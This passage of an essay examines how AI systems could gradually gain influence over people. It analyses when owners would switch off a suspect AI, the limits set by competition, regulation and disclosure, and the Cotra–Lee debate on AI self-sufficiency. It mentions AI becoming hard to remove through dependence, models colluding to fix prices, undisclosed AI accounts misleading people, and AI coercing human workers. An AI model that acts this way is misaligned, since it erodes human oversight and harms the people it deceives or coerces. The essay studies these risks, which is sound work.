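Barnett's "peaceful disempowerment", in which people lose relative power but still live well, has some precedents. Industrial growth made European nobles less important but did not necessarily make each of them worse off, and most other people gained. Many retired people also live comfortably on savings and pensions without producing anything.

Retired people can also vote, and they have children and friends who expect to retire. It is less clear who would defend people's property if people had nothing that AI systems needed. Assadi told AXRP that AI systems might defend it out of fear that they could lose their own property next. This year's best model will soon be obsolete, so it may have reason to support rules that protect the property of those who can no longer compete.

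That argument depends on AI systems seeing humans and old models as members of the same group. People protect the savings of the elderly but not the interests of chimpanzees, who also can't compete with us. The comparison isn't exact, because chimpanzees never had property rights, whereas people would start with nearly all the property and write the first laws. The best time to secure a comfortable retirement for humanity is therefore probably while AI systems still need people.

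### What holds AI influence back now?

Owners can switch an AI off or take its money, and at present this limits AI influence more than anything else. But an owner has to think that switching it off is worth the trouble. Suppose an AI that runs a company's accounts might be working towards an aim of its own. The owner should switch it off if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the suspicion is right, L is the harm the AI would do and C is the cost of doing without it. If L is $1 billion and C is $1 million, a 0.1% suspicion is enough. If the company now depends on the AI so heavily that C is $200 million, the owner needs to be 20% sure. The AI can therefore become harder to remove just by being useful, without resisting anyone. Users who are fond of a model raise the cost further, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

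Competition between AI systems also limits what any one of them can gain. Rivals can undercut its prices, expose its lies or offer the same advice without the slant. This protection weakens if one developer gets far ahead, if most companies rent copies of one model, or if the models agree to fix prices, as some did in the vending contest. Competition also pushes companies to remove human checks, so it could reduce people's collective influence even while it stops any single AI from dominating.

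Courts and regulators can fine a company, break it up or cancel its licence. But courts mostly act when somebody has broken a law, and the patient firm from the opening example hasn't. Taxes and competition law suit this case better because they can apply to a company that grew very large by honest means. Lobbying could weaken those laws, and a government that relied on AI companies for most of its revenue would have less reason to enforce them. A regulator may also lose the ability to judge a company independently. If it receives ten thousand pages of AI-written filings a week, it will have to use an AI to read them, perhaps one from the company it regulates.

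Disclosure rules let people know when they are dealing with an AI. Since 2019, California has banned undisclosed bots that mislead people in order to sell something or influence a vote, and the European Union's AI Act also requires disclosure when people talk to an AI. These rules would have covered some of what the accounts on the Reddit forum did. But a label doesn't show what an AI is trying to achieve, and people may come to ignore it as they ignore cookie notices. The rules may not require a label when a human proxy reads out an AI's words. It would be more useful to require companies to reveal who controls an agent, what instructions it has and where its money goes. Even so, an aim that a model picked up by accident in training wouldn't appear in those records.

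AP-NORC's poll report *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. This gives politicians a reason to act and helps explain why groups that favour AI safety have been able to raise so much campaign money. But the poll doesn't show what people would give up to slow AI down, and someone can want slower progress and still ask a chatbot for advice every evening. Jedlička lists both attachment to AI and reactance, the urge to push back when something threatens our freedom, among the forces that will shape how people respond. People could also become less hostile to AI as they come to rely on it, or fail to notice that an ordinary-looking company takes its orders from an AI.

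These checks partly depend on one another. Voters can't object to something that nobody has disclosed, and a regulator can't order a shutdown that would close every bank in the country. If one check weakens, others may weaken too, much as losing influence in the economy can lead to losing it in politics.

### When could people no longer take it back?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority. It repeats Kulveit and colleagues' call for research into the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically weak, and suggests tracking control over time to catch any decline early.

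Researchers could track, among other things, how many staff can still do their work without AI. If an office loses 10% of those remaining each year and doesn't replace them, about 35% are left after ten years and 12% after twenty. The office could still train new people then, but it would need enough experienced staff to teach them, and during the training it would have to either manage without the AI or keep trusting it.

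A more dramatic threshold is the point at which AI no longer needs human labour. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed this as a clearer milestone than AGI and thought it plausible within five to ten years. A self-sufficient AI population would run its own mines, power stations, chip factories and robots, so it could maintain itself and keep growing even if every person died of a plague. In *Import AI 462*, Clark treats progress towards this point as a measure of how much bargaining power people are losing.

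In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagreed sharply about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His middle estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

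Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because of their software, which could improve quickly. Lee points to the limits of their bodies compared with ours. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts.

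Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Doubling output every year would take about as long. Factories that made 10,000 robots in the first year would have made 100 million in total after about 13 years and a billion after about 17. To reach 100 million within Cotra's ten years, output would have to roughly triple every year, though AI might manage with fewer robots or use specialised machines for most of the work.

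Repairs could matter even more than production. To keep a million robots working, factories would have to make 100,000 replacements a year if each robot lasted ten years, but 52 million if each lasted a week. Lee's favourite example is Starship, whose simple delivery robots seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

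Another obstacle is knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep one particular machine from failing. Cotra expects companies to train AI on much of this knowledge, because automating the work would be very profitable when chip factories can't keep up with demand. She thinks AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Recent progress in mathematics and coding fits her view that AI will be clever enough, but it is little evidence about whether robots' joints will wear out.

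AI could also reach the milestone without humanoid robots. Cotra gives some weight to the possibility that very advanced AI would design tiny self-copying machines based partly on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks the technology might itself take decades to develop.

People's bargaining power may depend more on how many workers AI still needs than on when it stops needing any. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI could perhaps find enough people willing to help it, or force them to. She imagines unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces doing whatever the AI tells them, so it wouldn't need experts either. Lee agrees that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but thinks it would still take tens of millions of workers, because a mine in Chile needs somebody in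 Chile, and people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables. He also hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

Over the next few years, Lee plans to watch how many humanoid robots companies make, what the robots cost and how easy they are to repair. If companies instead automate 95–99% of each job with specialised machines and hire people for the rest, he will take it as a sign that AI still depends on people. Cotra wants somebody to map the whole chain of work that keeps AI running and track how many people work in it over time.

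Even a high count wouldn't guarantee that people could use their bargaining power. They depend on AI too, and a strike favours whoever can hold out longer. If data centres can run for a month without technicians, but hospitals and food deliveries can last only two days without the data centres, people will probably have to give in first. Gains in AI influence could therefore become very hard to reverse long before AI can operate without human help, unless hospitals, shops and banks keep a way to work without AI.
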